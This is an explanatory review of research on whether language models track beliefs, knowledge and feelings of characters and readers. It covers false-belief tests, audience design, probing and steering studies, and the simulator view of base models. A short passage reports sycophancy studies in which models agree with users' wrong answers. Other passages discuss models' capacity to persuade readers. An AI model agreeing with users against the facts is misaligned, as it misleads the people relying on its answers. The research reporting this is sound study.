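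The ability to track beliefs appears late in training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, saved at successive points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. Only the larger OLMo 2 models rose above chance, toward the end of the main stage of training. The 13-billion-parameter model could easily answer factual questions, such as where an object was at the start, earlier in training, as you'd expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts.

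That model's understanding of the stories was patchy, though. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. On stories of this kind, the model could generally identify who moved the object but not who had first put it away. When a story ended with the equivalent of "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favor the garage, although Marta had just moved the wine herself. Post-training helped with the hardest version, in which a character has a false belief and the story doesn't say "thinks".

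### The dispute over altered stories

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models could pass false-belief tests. Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied with slightly altered versions of the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them. In the original, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still failed to recognize that the person's belief would be different. The mistake suggests that the model, which was post-trained, had matched the story to a familiar pattern.

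Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a stricter test of 40 tasks. Each task had a false-belief story, three control stories in which nobody is mistaken, and a reversed copy of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. GPT-4, also post-trained, solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent. A model that always answered as if someone were mistaken would solve none, because it would get the control stories wrong.

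In the same year, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all post-trained for chat, with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests that included irony, hints and social blunders. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of the tests, but poorly on blunders, where a character says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could infer the speaker's ignorance but tended not to commit to an answer. Llama 2 outscored both people and GPT-4 on blunders, but apparently because it tended to answer that speakers were ignorant regardless of the story, so its higher score doesn't show that it understood people better.

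Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories, to find another weakness. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 percent on each question.

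The paper's updated results include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It scored 98.5 percent on awareness, 64.4 percent on behavior and 40.0 percent on judgment. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored higher on behavior (73.8 percent) and judgment (65.8 percent). Both models are post-trained, as are the others that did well. The low judgment scores may be partly due to the wording of the question, since "reasonable" can refer to how things turned out as well as to what Mary knew. This ambiguity doesn't explain the errors about behavior. In another story, for example, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, asked to think step by step, predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control.

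Reminding a model of its own answer about a character's awareness greatly improved its answers to other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behavior and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judgment. Without the reminder, it could work out what a character knew but often didn't use this to answer a different question. A model that writes for people could fail in the same way. It might correctly say, if asked, that a customer has never heard of a product's rival, but still write an advertisement full of comparisons with that rival.

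### Newer models and what their scores mean

The classic stories are now too easy for leading models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that the post-trained models GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all got full marks on Sally-Anne stories, including ones about what one character believes that another believes. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave GPT-5 a test on which adults tend to be swayed by their own knowledge of where an object really is. GPT-5 showed no such bias and put almost all its probability on the place where the character would look.

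De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, two for each of seven types. Claude got full marks on five of the types when it reasoned before answering, but only 70 percent of the points on those five when it didn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning first, Claude wrongly answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, but it changed its answer when asked why.

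None of the models got full marks on any example of the other two types. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This answer presumably lost marks because the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see where it was when he came in. Four stories are too few to show how common such failures are, but this one resembles GPT-3.5's failure with the transparent bag three years earlier.

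*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their theory-of-mind scores. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. That would also fit this result if too much reasoning leads models to wrong answers.

Whether high scores amount to theory of mind depends partly on how one defines the term. Trott and colleagues set out three positions. People who take the "duck test" view, that anything that quacks like a duck is probably a duck, would accept the same evidence from a model that they accept from infants and apes. Others hold that a system without a body or a social life can't attribute beliefs, so if a model passes the test, the test is faulty. Ullman takes the middle position that a test can be valid for people but not for models, because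 the two may reach their answers by different processes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that much of the disagreement arises because researchers don't specify whether a model should match people's behavior or the computations behind it.

Trott and colleagues point out that people who do well on one theory-of-mind test often don't do well on another, which suggests that the tests measure several loosely related skills. If so, a language model's good scores on stories about characters such as Sally are weak evidence about what it does with its own reader. This matters more for the claim about readers than the dispute over the phrase "theory of mind" does, since a language model could represent its reader without working as a human mind does.

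### What the other player knows

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In its game, two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. For example, one might be a nurse and the other a gardener, and the words might be "syringe", "trowel", "gloves" and "house".

If both know the other's profession, the sensible choice is "gloves", which suits both. If the nurse knows that the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the nurse, both should pick "trowel". The gardener has no reason to think of "syringe" or to see anything special in "gloves", and the nurse has to allow for that. If neither knows the other's profession, the expected answer is "house", an everyday word with no link to either job. (That one is debatable, since it isn't obvious that a stranger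 would settle on "house".)

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two versions. It struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to reflect on what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only about 20 to 30 percent of games when just one player was informed. Random picks would match the expected word 6 percent of the time. The informed player usually erred by ignoring the other's ignorance. The results show that a model can do well on standard tests and still confuse its own knowledge with someone else's. They don't show whether a base model could succeed at the game, because all 14 models were post-trained.

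### Fitting words to the listener

In 1987 the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark had New Yorkers describe pictures of their city. They used names such as "Citicorp Building" with people who knew New York, and longer phrases such as "the building with the slanted roof" with people who didn't. In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues adapted this experiment for the post-trained models GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5.

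One study used 80 photographs of landmarks, half from New York and half from San Francisco. The user asked for a description after claiming either to live and work in the city or to live in an isolated region outside the United States and never to have been abroad. GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 75 words for the local and 88 for the outsider, GPT-4-turbo's 126 and 165, and Gemini's 51 and 64. Names made up 3 or 4 percent of the words for the local and 1 or 2 percent for the outsider.

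Two variations changed the purpose of the description. When users asked for something they could remember and retell, the difference in length between audiences stayed about the same, but the difference in names grew. GPT-4o's share of names was 4.4 percent for locals and 0.3 percent for outsiders. When users asked for enough visual detail to draw the scene, both audiences got long descriptions, and only GPT-4-turbo's were reliably longer for outsiders. This makes sense, because a building's name doesn't help much with drawing it from a description alone.

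People also shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on, since they can rely on what the listener has already understood. To test whether language models do the same, Ryskin and colleagues showed GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo the same five pictures three times, in a different order each time. The user was friendly and wrote shorter messages each time. From the first answer to the second, GPT-4o's descriptions shrank by about 40 tokens and GPT-4-turbo's by about 68.

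When the user's messages stayed the same length, however, GPT-4-turbo's descriptions shrank by only half as much, and GPT-4o's showed no clear change. With a grid of 16 pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was longer than its first. The researchers suspect that the models were largely copying the length of the user's messages. The descriptions may also have shrunk because the user asked for less in the shorter messages. In the last one, the user only asked whether the arrangement had changed, while in the longer version the user asked the model to explain how. Either way, the results give little evidence that the models kept track of what the user had learned.

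The difference between locals and outsiders persisted through all these changes except the drawing task. This is fairly good evidence that models adapt their words to a listener when told who the listener is. However, a simple association between "never been abroad" and fewer place names could produce much of the difference, and nobody ran the experiment on a base model. How well models choose their words also depends on what they have to convey. In *ExpressivityBench*, Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026) asked models to convey something without naming it, such as sadness in a poem, and found that they were good at emotions but worse than human writers at social signals.

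Listeners have feelings as well as knowledge, and sometimes a speaker has to choose between the two. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this choice with an extension of the rational speech act model. A typical scenario is that a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and asks how it was. The speaker picks from eight phrases, such as "terrible" and "not amazing". In the simplest version of the model, a phrase u has the score:

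score(u) = φ × ln P(true rating | u) + (1 − φ) × expected rating after u

P(true rating | u) is the probability the listener assigns to the true rating after hearing the phrase u, and the expected rating represents how good the phrase makes the listener feel. The weight φ ranges from 0, for a speaker who cares only about feelings, to 1, for one who cares only about information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "terrible" makes the friend 80 percent sure of one star and 20 percent sure of two, for an expected rating of 1.2. "Not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely, for an expected rating of 2.5. If φ is 0.37, "terrible" scores 0.67 and "not amazing" scores 1.06, so the speaker will tend to choose the kinder phrase, "not amazing." If φ is 0.7, "terrible" scores 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.22, so the speaker will probably say "terrible."

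In the full model, speakers also care how they come across, and φ is the balance between informativeness and kindness they want the listener to see in them. In an earlier study by Yoon and colleagues, φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for people trying to be kind. People trying to be both often called a bad cake "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that didn't, meaning they gave more weight to conveying information. The versions compared were often different models, such as ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The team also trained Llama and Qwen models on two collections of feedback. The collection that emphasized being helpful and harmless made the models give more weight to the listener's feelings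 than the more varied collection did. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, but Llama and Qwen still differed at the end.

Post-training can therefore change how much a model spares a listener's feelings. The study can't show what next-token prediction contributes, because the Llama and Qwen models it calls base models had already had instruction training. A good fit also doesn't prove that a model estimates anyone's feelings. The formula summarizes choices among eight phrases, and a model that had only learned what polite people say about cakes might make the same choices.

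### Predicting a mind and planning to change it

One version of the cake scenario asks the model what a particular speaker would be most likely to say in a conversation the model isn't part of. Whoever answers the question about Sally is also an observer, and their answer can't affect where she looks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call such tests "spectatorial". They point out that one can predict where Sally will look by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her.

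Planning theory of mind also requires finding out what someone thinks and using that to choose what to say. Suppose you want to persuade a friend to become vegan. It would help to know whether she cares about animals or the environment, and how much time she spends cooking. If you don't know, you have to ask or pick up hints. Then you have to predict how she'd react to each thing you might say, and choose accordingly.

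A model can pass every false-belief test about Sally without modeling its reader's beliefs or reactions. It may not infer what its reader believes, or it may have the relevant information and not use it, as happened in the moldy chips test. The city pictures test doesn't show whether a model can infer a reader's knowledge on its own, because the user said at the start whether they knew the city.

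A base model might also produce the results of planning without planning, by repeating the reassurances common in appeals like Rokia's. This could work well on typical donors but fail with a donor who has an unusual worry.

A test of planning has to make the model a participant whose success depends on finding out what someone believes and changing it. Moore and colleagues do this with a persuasion game called MindGames. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) uses tasks in which a model has to lead someone to form a belief by acting instead of talking.

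## Representations of other people's beliefs inside models

A model's answers don't show how it produced them. A correct answer about Sally could come from information about her beliefs or from a learned pattern of wording. Researchers examine the numbers inside the model to tell the two apart.

### How probes and interventions work

A language model processes text in successive stages, known as layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, 5,120 of them in the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B. A probe tries to read one fact from such a list. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

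p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list, w is the weights and b is a constant. Suppose the list has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5. The total is 2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the user is, say, a child. Researchers choose the weights using texts for which they know the answer, then test the probe on other texts.

A probe can score well because the text gives the answer away. If the children in the test conversations all mention homework, the probe only has to detect "homework". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from all of it:

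share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a small transformer combined the results of several studies, and a probe measured how well it represented a quantity that depends on how much the studies really disagree. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the transformer got worse at representing the quantity. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 82 percent of the range between them, up from 78 percent.

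A probe can beat the baseline even if the model doesn't use the information the probe found. An *intervention* tests whether the model uses it by changing the internal activity and watching the output. Researchers can push the activity in a chosen direction, called steering, or replace it with activity from the same model reading a different text. If the output changes as predicted, and a random push of the same size doesn't have that effect, the model responds to the information. Steering is usually the weaker test, because a strong push can create activity that no real text would produce.

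### What a writer feels

An early example is a network that learned to predict Amazon reviews and came to track whether they were favorable. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the network, which predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running memory of 4,096 numbers. One of those numbers tracked sentiment, and it alone could classify IMDb movie reviews as favorable or unfavorable with 92.3 percent accuracy. Using all 4,096 raised the accuracy only to 92.9 percent.

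The network was trained only to predict the next byte, yet a single number inside it held almost all of its information about sentiment. This is more surprising than the accuracy, since a conventional classifier that looked at short runs of words had already reached 91.9 percent. The number also affected the text the network generated. Fixing it at 1 produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" and fixing it at −1 produced lines such as "A waste of time and money," though some of the negative reviews still included a positive sentence.

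This is clear evidence that predicting text can produce a representation of a writer's feelings, and that the representation can shape what the network writes. But a customer's feelings about a hammock needn't include any thought of who will read the review.

### What a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of a character's beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or misses. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained separate probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

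They applied the probes to the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could identify whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 percent of the time. Counting words wouldn't be enough to predict her belief, because the answer depends on both what Noor saw and which milk the statement names.

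The team then steered the best heads in the direction that marks a statement as false but believed by the character. The table gives the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly. "Both" means that the model was right both when the character sees the change and when the character misses it.

| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
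| Mistral, random push | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral got much better at distinguishing the two versions. DeepSeek did better on one version and worse on the other, so steering may just have made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken. Mistral's result is therefore better evidence that a model uses information about a character's beliefs. The same direction also helped Mistral predict what mistaken characters would do, raising its accuracy from 30 to 40 percent.

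In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how larger models answer questions about what characters believe. In one kind of story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. To answer what Carla believes her container holds, the model has to connect Carla, the container and the drink.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and her container. When the question mentions Carla and the container, the model matches their markers to the stored ones and gets the marker for the second drink. It looks back to retrieve the word "coffee" only once it has this marker.

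To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a second story, with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks. The answer to that story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activity at the final token of this second prompt into the model's run on the first. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The theory predicts this, because the copied activity would mean "the first drink", and beer is the first drink in Bob and Carla's story. This result is hard to explain if the model was only matching familiar phrases.

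Other stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Replacing the model's internal activity for "cannot see" with its activity for "can see" changed its answer from "unknown" to the right drink, so the model also uses information about who saw what.

These experiments used 80 simple examples that the model already answered correctly, with instructions on when to say "unknown". The order markers aren't specific to beliefs and could equally help a model keep track of who lives in which house. Bob and Carla also never read anything the model writes. The model may work out what Carla believes only when asked, whereas an author explaining something has to consider what the reader knows without being prompted.

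### Who the user is

In a chat, the user is the reader of the model's reply. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether LLaMa2Chat-13B internally represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked suitable labeled human conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate conversations with users of each type. To the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and probed the model's activations at the last token. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the attribute.

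For the intervention, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute, including how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward a different type of user each time. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the user types in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Before steering, the model's answer to a question about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. When the model was steered toward a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

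Nineteen people then chatted with the model, and some of the time they could see the probes' readings of them. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were 78 percent accurate on average. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender was annoyed when the model suggested dresses. The display showed that the model had wrongly classed him as female, which was consistent with those suggestions.

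Garg compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe's high accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model does more than register word choice. The interventions are better evidence, although they leave some doubt about what the steering changes. Steering toward "low socioeconomic status" might make the model write for someone with little money, or it might just make cheap travel a more likely topic.

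In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about users from more natural conversations. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, intentions and trust in AI. They then compressed each model's activity after a conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression during training until the copy's answers about the user were similar to the original model's. The copy had no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain much of what the original model had inferred.

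Editing those numbers changed Llama's answers about the user to the intended ones in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random push. The edits weren't very precise, because they also changed 37 percent of answers about other attributes. Changing what a model inferred about the user's intentions could also change whether it refused the same harmful request. Another edit changed the protagonist of a story. The model might have been tailoring the story to the reader, but the numbers could also represent ideas such as gender or wealth, whoever they apply to.

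Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that openly stated or strongly hinted at a user's attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. Chen's near-perfect figures come from invented conversations, so they may similarly overstate how well the probes would perform on natural ones.

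Knowing that a reader is a wealthy graduate helps a persuader choose what to say, but the persuader also needs to know what that particular reader believes.

### What the user knows and feels

The evidence that models represent a user's knowledge is weaker. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that seven models tended to agree with a user who wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Telling the models how expert the user was made little difference, and their internal activity for experts and novices largely overlapped. Models do give locals and outsiders different descriptions of a city, so they may track knowledge when they explain something but not when they answer a quiz.

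*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models agree with users because they treat a user's opinion as evidence about the answer and give it too much weight, not because they work out what the user wants to hear. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models more often sided with the source, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to please. But a model that weighs evidence well should also trust an expert user more than a novice, and the seven models didn't. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads that help turn a user's stated opinion into agreement. Disabling them greatly reduced agreement and left factual accuracy mostly intact, which could happen under either explanation.

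Steering can also make explanations fit a group's knowledge. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) describes steering models with facts typical of a group, such as pilots' understanding of aerodynamics. With the facts only in the prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.239 for how specific its explanations were to the group. Steering raised the score to 0.457. But the facts describe people who wrote answers on the website Stack Exchange, so steering may make the model write as a pilot would instead of explaining things for pilots.

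The evidence for emotions is better. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's chat model. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a direction in its activity for each emotion. They then used dialogues in which they had chosen each speaker's emotion separately. During a speaker's turn, the model represented that speaker's anger, for example, in one direction and the other speaker's anger in a nearly perpendicular one. The same two sets of directions appeared whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two people with ordinary names.

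The researchers tested these directions by steering Claude's replies to a user who wrote only "Hi, Claude." When steered toward being afraid itself, Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. When steered toward the *other* speaker being afraid, it told the user, "You're safe." When steered toward the other speaker being angry, it apologized. These are single examples, and some other replies were incoherent, but they suggest that the model uses information about its reader's emotions to choose a response. The direction for an angry other speaker was also somewhat similar to those for feeling sorry or guilty, so it may partly represent how to react to that anger.

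However, the emotion a model represents isn't necessarily the reader's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can attribute fear to a fictional character, a user or its own persona. In one of Sofroniew's tests, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol. Activity in the "terrified" direction was higher when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user was equally cheerful in both cases, so the model was representing the danger rather than the user's mood.

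Even the directions for the other speaker concern that person's feelings in the conversation so far. A persuader has to predict how a reader will feel after the next sentence, and these experiments didn't test for such a prediction.

### What base models contain

Radford's network and the one Andreas trained on an invented encyclopedia learned only by predicting text. But the main experiments on characters' beliefs and users' attributes all used post-trained models, so they can't show whether those representations came from text prediction or from post-training.

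Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, using the emotion directions they found from stories. Activity along these directions was similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The base model therefore seems to have already had the emotion concepts, and post-training changed when they were active.

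The researchers didn't repeat this comparison for the other speaker's emotions. They suspect those representations also come from predicting text, because the model uses them for any two people in a dialogue. This is plausible, since novels and forum threads are full of people responding to each other's feelings. Representations of a user's age or education could have come from the same kind of text, but post-training might have strengthened these representations by rewarding answers that suited the people judging the answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the interventions on the base versions of Llama and OLMo, which are openly available.

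## The simulator view and the writer's imagined reader

Nobody reads a base model's output during training. The model predicts the next token of a document that someone else has already finished, and its prediction doesn't affect the text that follows. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that such a model has no incentive to work out the consequences of its own output. It learns about the readers other people wrote for, and the simulator view describes how it does this.

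### The predictor and its characters

In *Simulators*, janus separates two things that people tend to call by one name: the *simulator*, which is the trained network, and the *simulacra*, which are the people and things that appear in the text it generates. For example, according to *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model asked to finish a romance novel simulates a romance author.

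Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics and the simulacra to objects that obey them. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so one student's failure doesn't show that every student would fail. Similarly, a generated letter that misjudges its readers shows what one character can do, and another prompt may produce a character who judges them more accurately.

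Loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words the writer actually wrote, whether or not those words help the writer or a character achieve a goal. Ambitious villains in stories often overlook something and fall, so a good predictor will give weight to that outcome, however badly the villain wants to win. Janus calls the general point the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. The objective therefore rewards the model for matching how persuasive or inept a document's writing is.

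Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. Without words like "believes" and "wants", people find it hard to predict what a chatbot will say, but taken literally, these words suggest a humanlike mind. Saying that the chatbot plays a character who believes something avoids that suggestion. If a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final says that France are the football world champions, Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a well-informed person from 2018.

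Unlike a human actor, who usually studies a part in advance, a base model has no fixed part to study. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that "thinks of an object" gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. In their view, the model doesn't commit to one character either, and the same should hold for imagined readers. A letter that begins "Dear friend" could be for a stranger or for someone who has donated for ten years, and the model needn't commit to either until the text makes clear which it is.

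Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think of a language model as predicting everything that leads to a text appearing in its training data. They compare data collection to a camera pointed at the world. Something happens, someone writes about it, a website publishes the text, and a program collects and filters the page. They find it implausible that simulating only the author would be enough for a capable model, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, a letter of complaint to a bank depends on what the bank did.

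They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate environment in more detail than the rest of the world, since the gains in prediction get smaller as the detail increases. The reader a writer is addressing affects the text about as directly as anything in that environment, so on this account a good predictor should represent that reader fairly well.

### A reader inside each writer

If the model predicts a writer, and the writer pictures a reader, then the sum over writers and imagined readers takes a nested form, with w for the writer and r for the reader:

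p(text) = Σ_w Σ_r p(w) × p(r | w) × p(text | w, r)

The first factor is how common such writers are. The second is how likely such a writer is to picture a particular reader, and the third is how likely the writer is to produce this text for that reader. The formula doesn't include the person who actually reads the letter.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends keeps the same persona, so in the formula w stays the same and r changes.

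Suppose a charity's letter begins, "Dear friend, the village well ran dry in March. Your $20 will". An experienced fundraiser pictures a stranger who wonders where the money will go, and continues, "pay for an hour of drilling, and we'll send you a photo of the new pump." A clumsy one continues, "support phase two of our integrated water and sanitation strategy," because they picture someone who already knows the charity's plans.

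To use invented numbers, say the seasoned fundraiser pictures the doubtful stranger 90 percent of the time and the clumsy one only 20 percent of the time. Either of them, when picturing the stranger, says concretely what the money buys 80 percent of the time. When picturing an insider, they do so only 10 percent of the time. The probability of a concrete continuation is then:

seasoned: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

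clumsy: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

If the opening gives no clue to which kind of fundraiser wrote it, and both kinds are equally common, an ideal predictor gives the concrete continuation a probability of 48.5 percent. If the letterhead has a spelling mistake that is nine times as likely to come from the clumsy fundraiser, the probability drops to 29 percent. If the letterhead is instead polished in a way that is nine times as likely to come from the seasoned fundraiser, the probability rises to 68 percent. The donors and the model's information about them are the same in all three cases. The letterhead changes only which fundraiser's idea of a donor the model uses.

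Janus notes that characters in fiction pursue their own ends, while the implied author has different ones. If a novel contains a con man's letter to a widow, the letter has to win over the widow, but the novelist may want the reader to see through it. A model that had learned to write such letters from novels might put the clues meant for the novel's reader into real letters.

### Readers as writers picture them

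The literary scholar Walter Ong (1974), in *Writer's Audience is Always a Fiction*, argued that writers and readers must both take on fictional roles, even in the most personal letters. The phrase "other caring sponsors" in the Rokia appeal offers its reader such a role. In the 1975 essay that followed the lecture, Ong contrasted writers with oral storytellers, who can see when their listeners are tiring and adjust the story. Writers have to imagine their audience, and he thought they learn to do this largely from earlier writers, who had learned it from writers before them.

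A base model is an extreme case of this, because it learns only from text and never observes listeners' reactions firsthand. Text most directly shows p(r | w), the readers that writers picture.

Actual readers influence the text less directly, through replies and selection, and by teaching writers what works. A fundraiser whose letters bring in no money will probably change the letters or leave the job, so the conventions that remain should carry some information about donors. But a convention can also survive because fundraisers copy one another, and a model will learn it just as readily.

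A cleverer prompt may not solve this problem. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between conditioning a model on a fact and conditioning it on an observation, and say that a prompt can only do the second. Suppose you put "This letter raised a record sum" above a blank page, hoping for a letter that works on real donors. The model would predict what usually follows such a sentence in the kind of text it has seen. The prompt selects letters that somebody described as successful, so the result might be a successful appeal or a marketing blog's made-up example.

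### Predicting more than the writer knows

A model could still know more about readers than the writers it predicts do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes, whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Predicting a careless person's mistakes is also harder than making them, because the predictor has to work out which mistakes that person will make.

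A clumsy fundraiser doesn't realize that a letter full of jargon is off-putting. If someone posts the letter on a forum, a model trained on the thread has to predict both the jargon and the reply, "What do they actually want the money for?" Predicting the reply takes information about readers that the fundraiser lacked. A model could therefore have better information about readers than many of the writers it imitates, but use it only when predicting readers' replies.

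This is compatible with janus's account, in which a character can be less skilled than the model that produces it. *Simulators* also argues that a model can learn to do more than the most capable person in its data could, because it can pick up regularities from everyone's text combined.

But a hard task doesn't guarantee a model that can do it, and language models don't factor very large numbers when predicting the next token. Their capacity is limited, and learning to guess exactly which odd phrase a careless writer will choose reduces the loss little for the capacity it uses. Yudkowsky's argument removes one limit on what models could learn about readers, but it doesn't show how much they learn. Any extra information also has to appear in the text the model writes. A base model that correctly continues the clumsy letter will keep it clumsy. To get a better letter, you might have the model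 write the forum replies first, and then a second draft by someone who has read them.

### Does a model simulate anything?

Some critics accept most of what janus says about prediction but reject the word "simulator". Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, gives the example of a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. Greenblatt estimates that an OpenAI model assigned about a 90 percent probability to the story being from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably couldn't identify which Onion writer wrote it, so its prediction covered many possible authors rather than simulating one.

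The nested formula already allows for this, because it sums over writers and readers. But the objection counts against the idea that the model represents one definite reader. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Hubinger largely agreed, and said that *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the word "predictor" for reasons like these.

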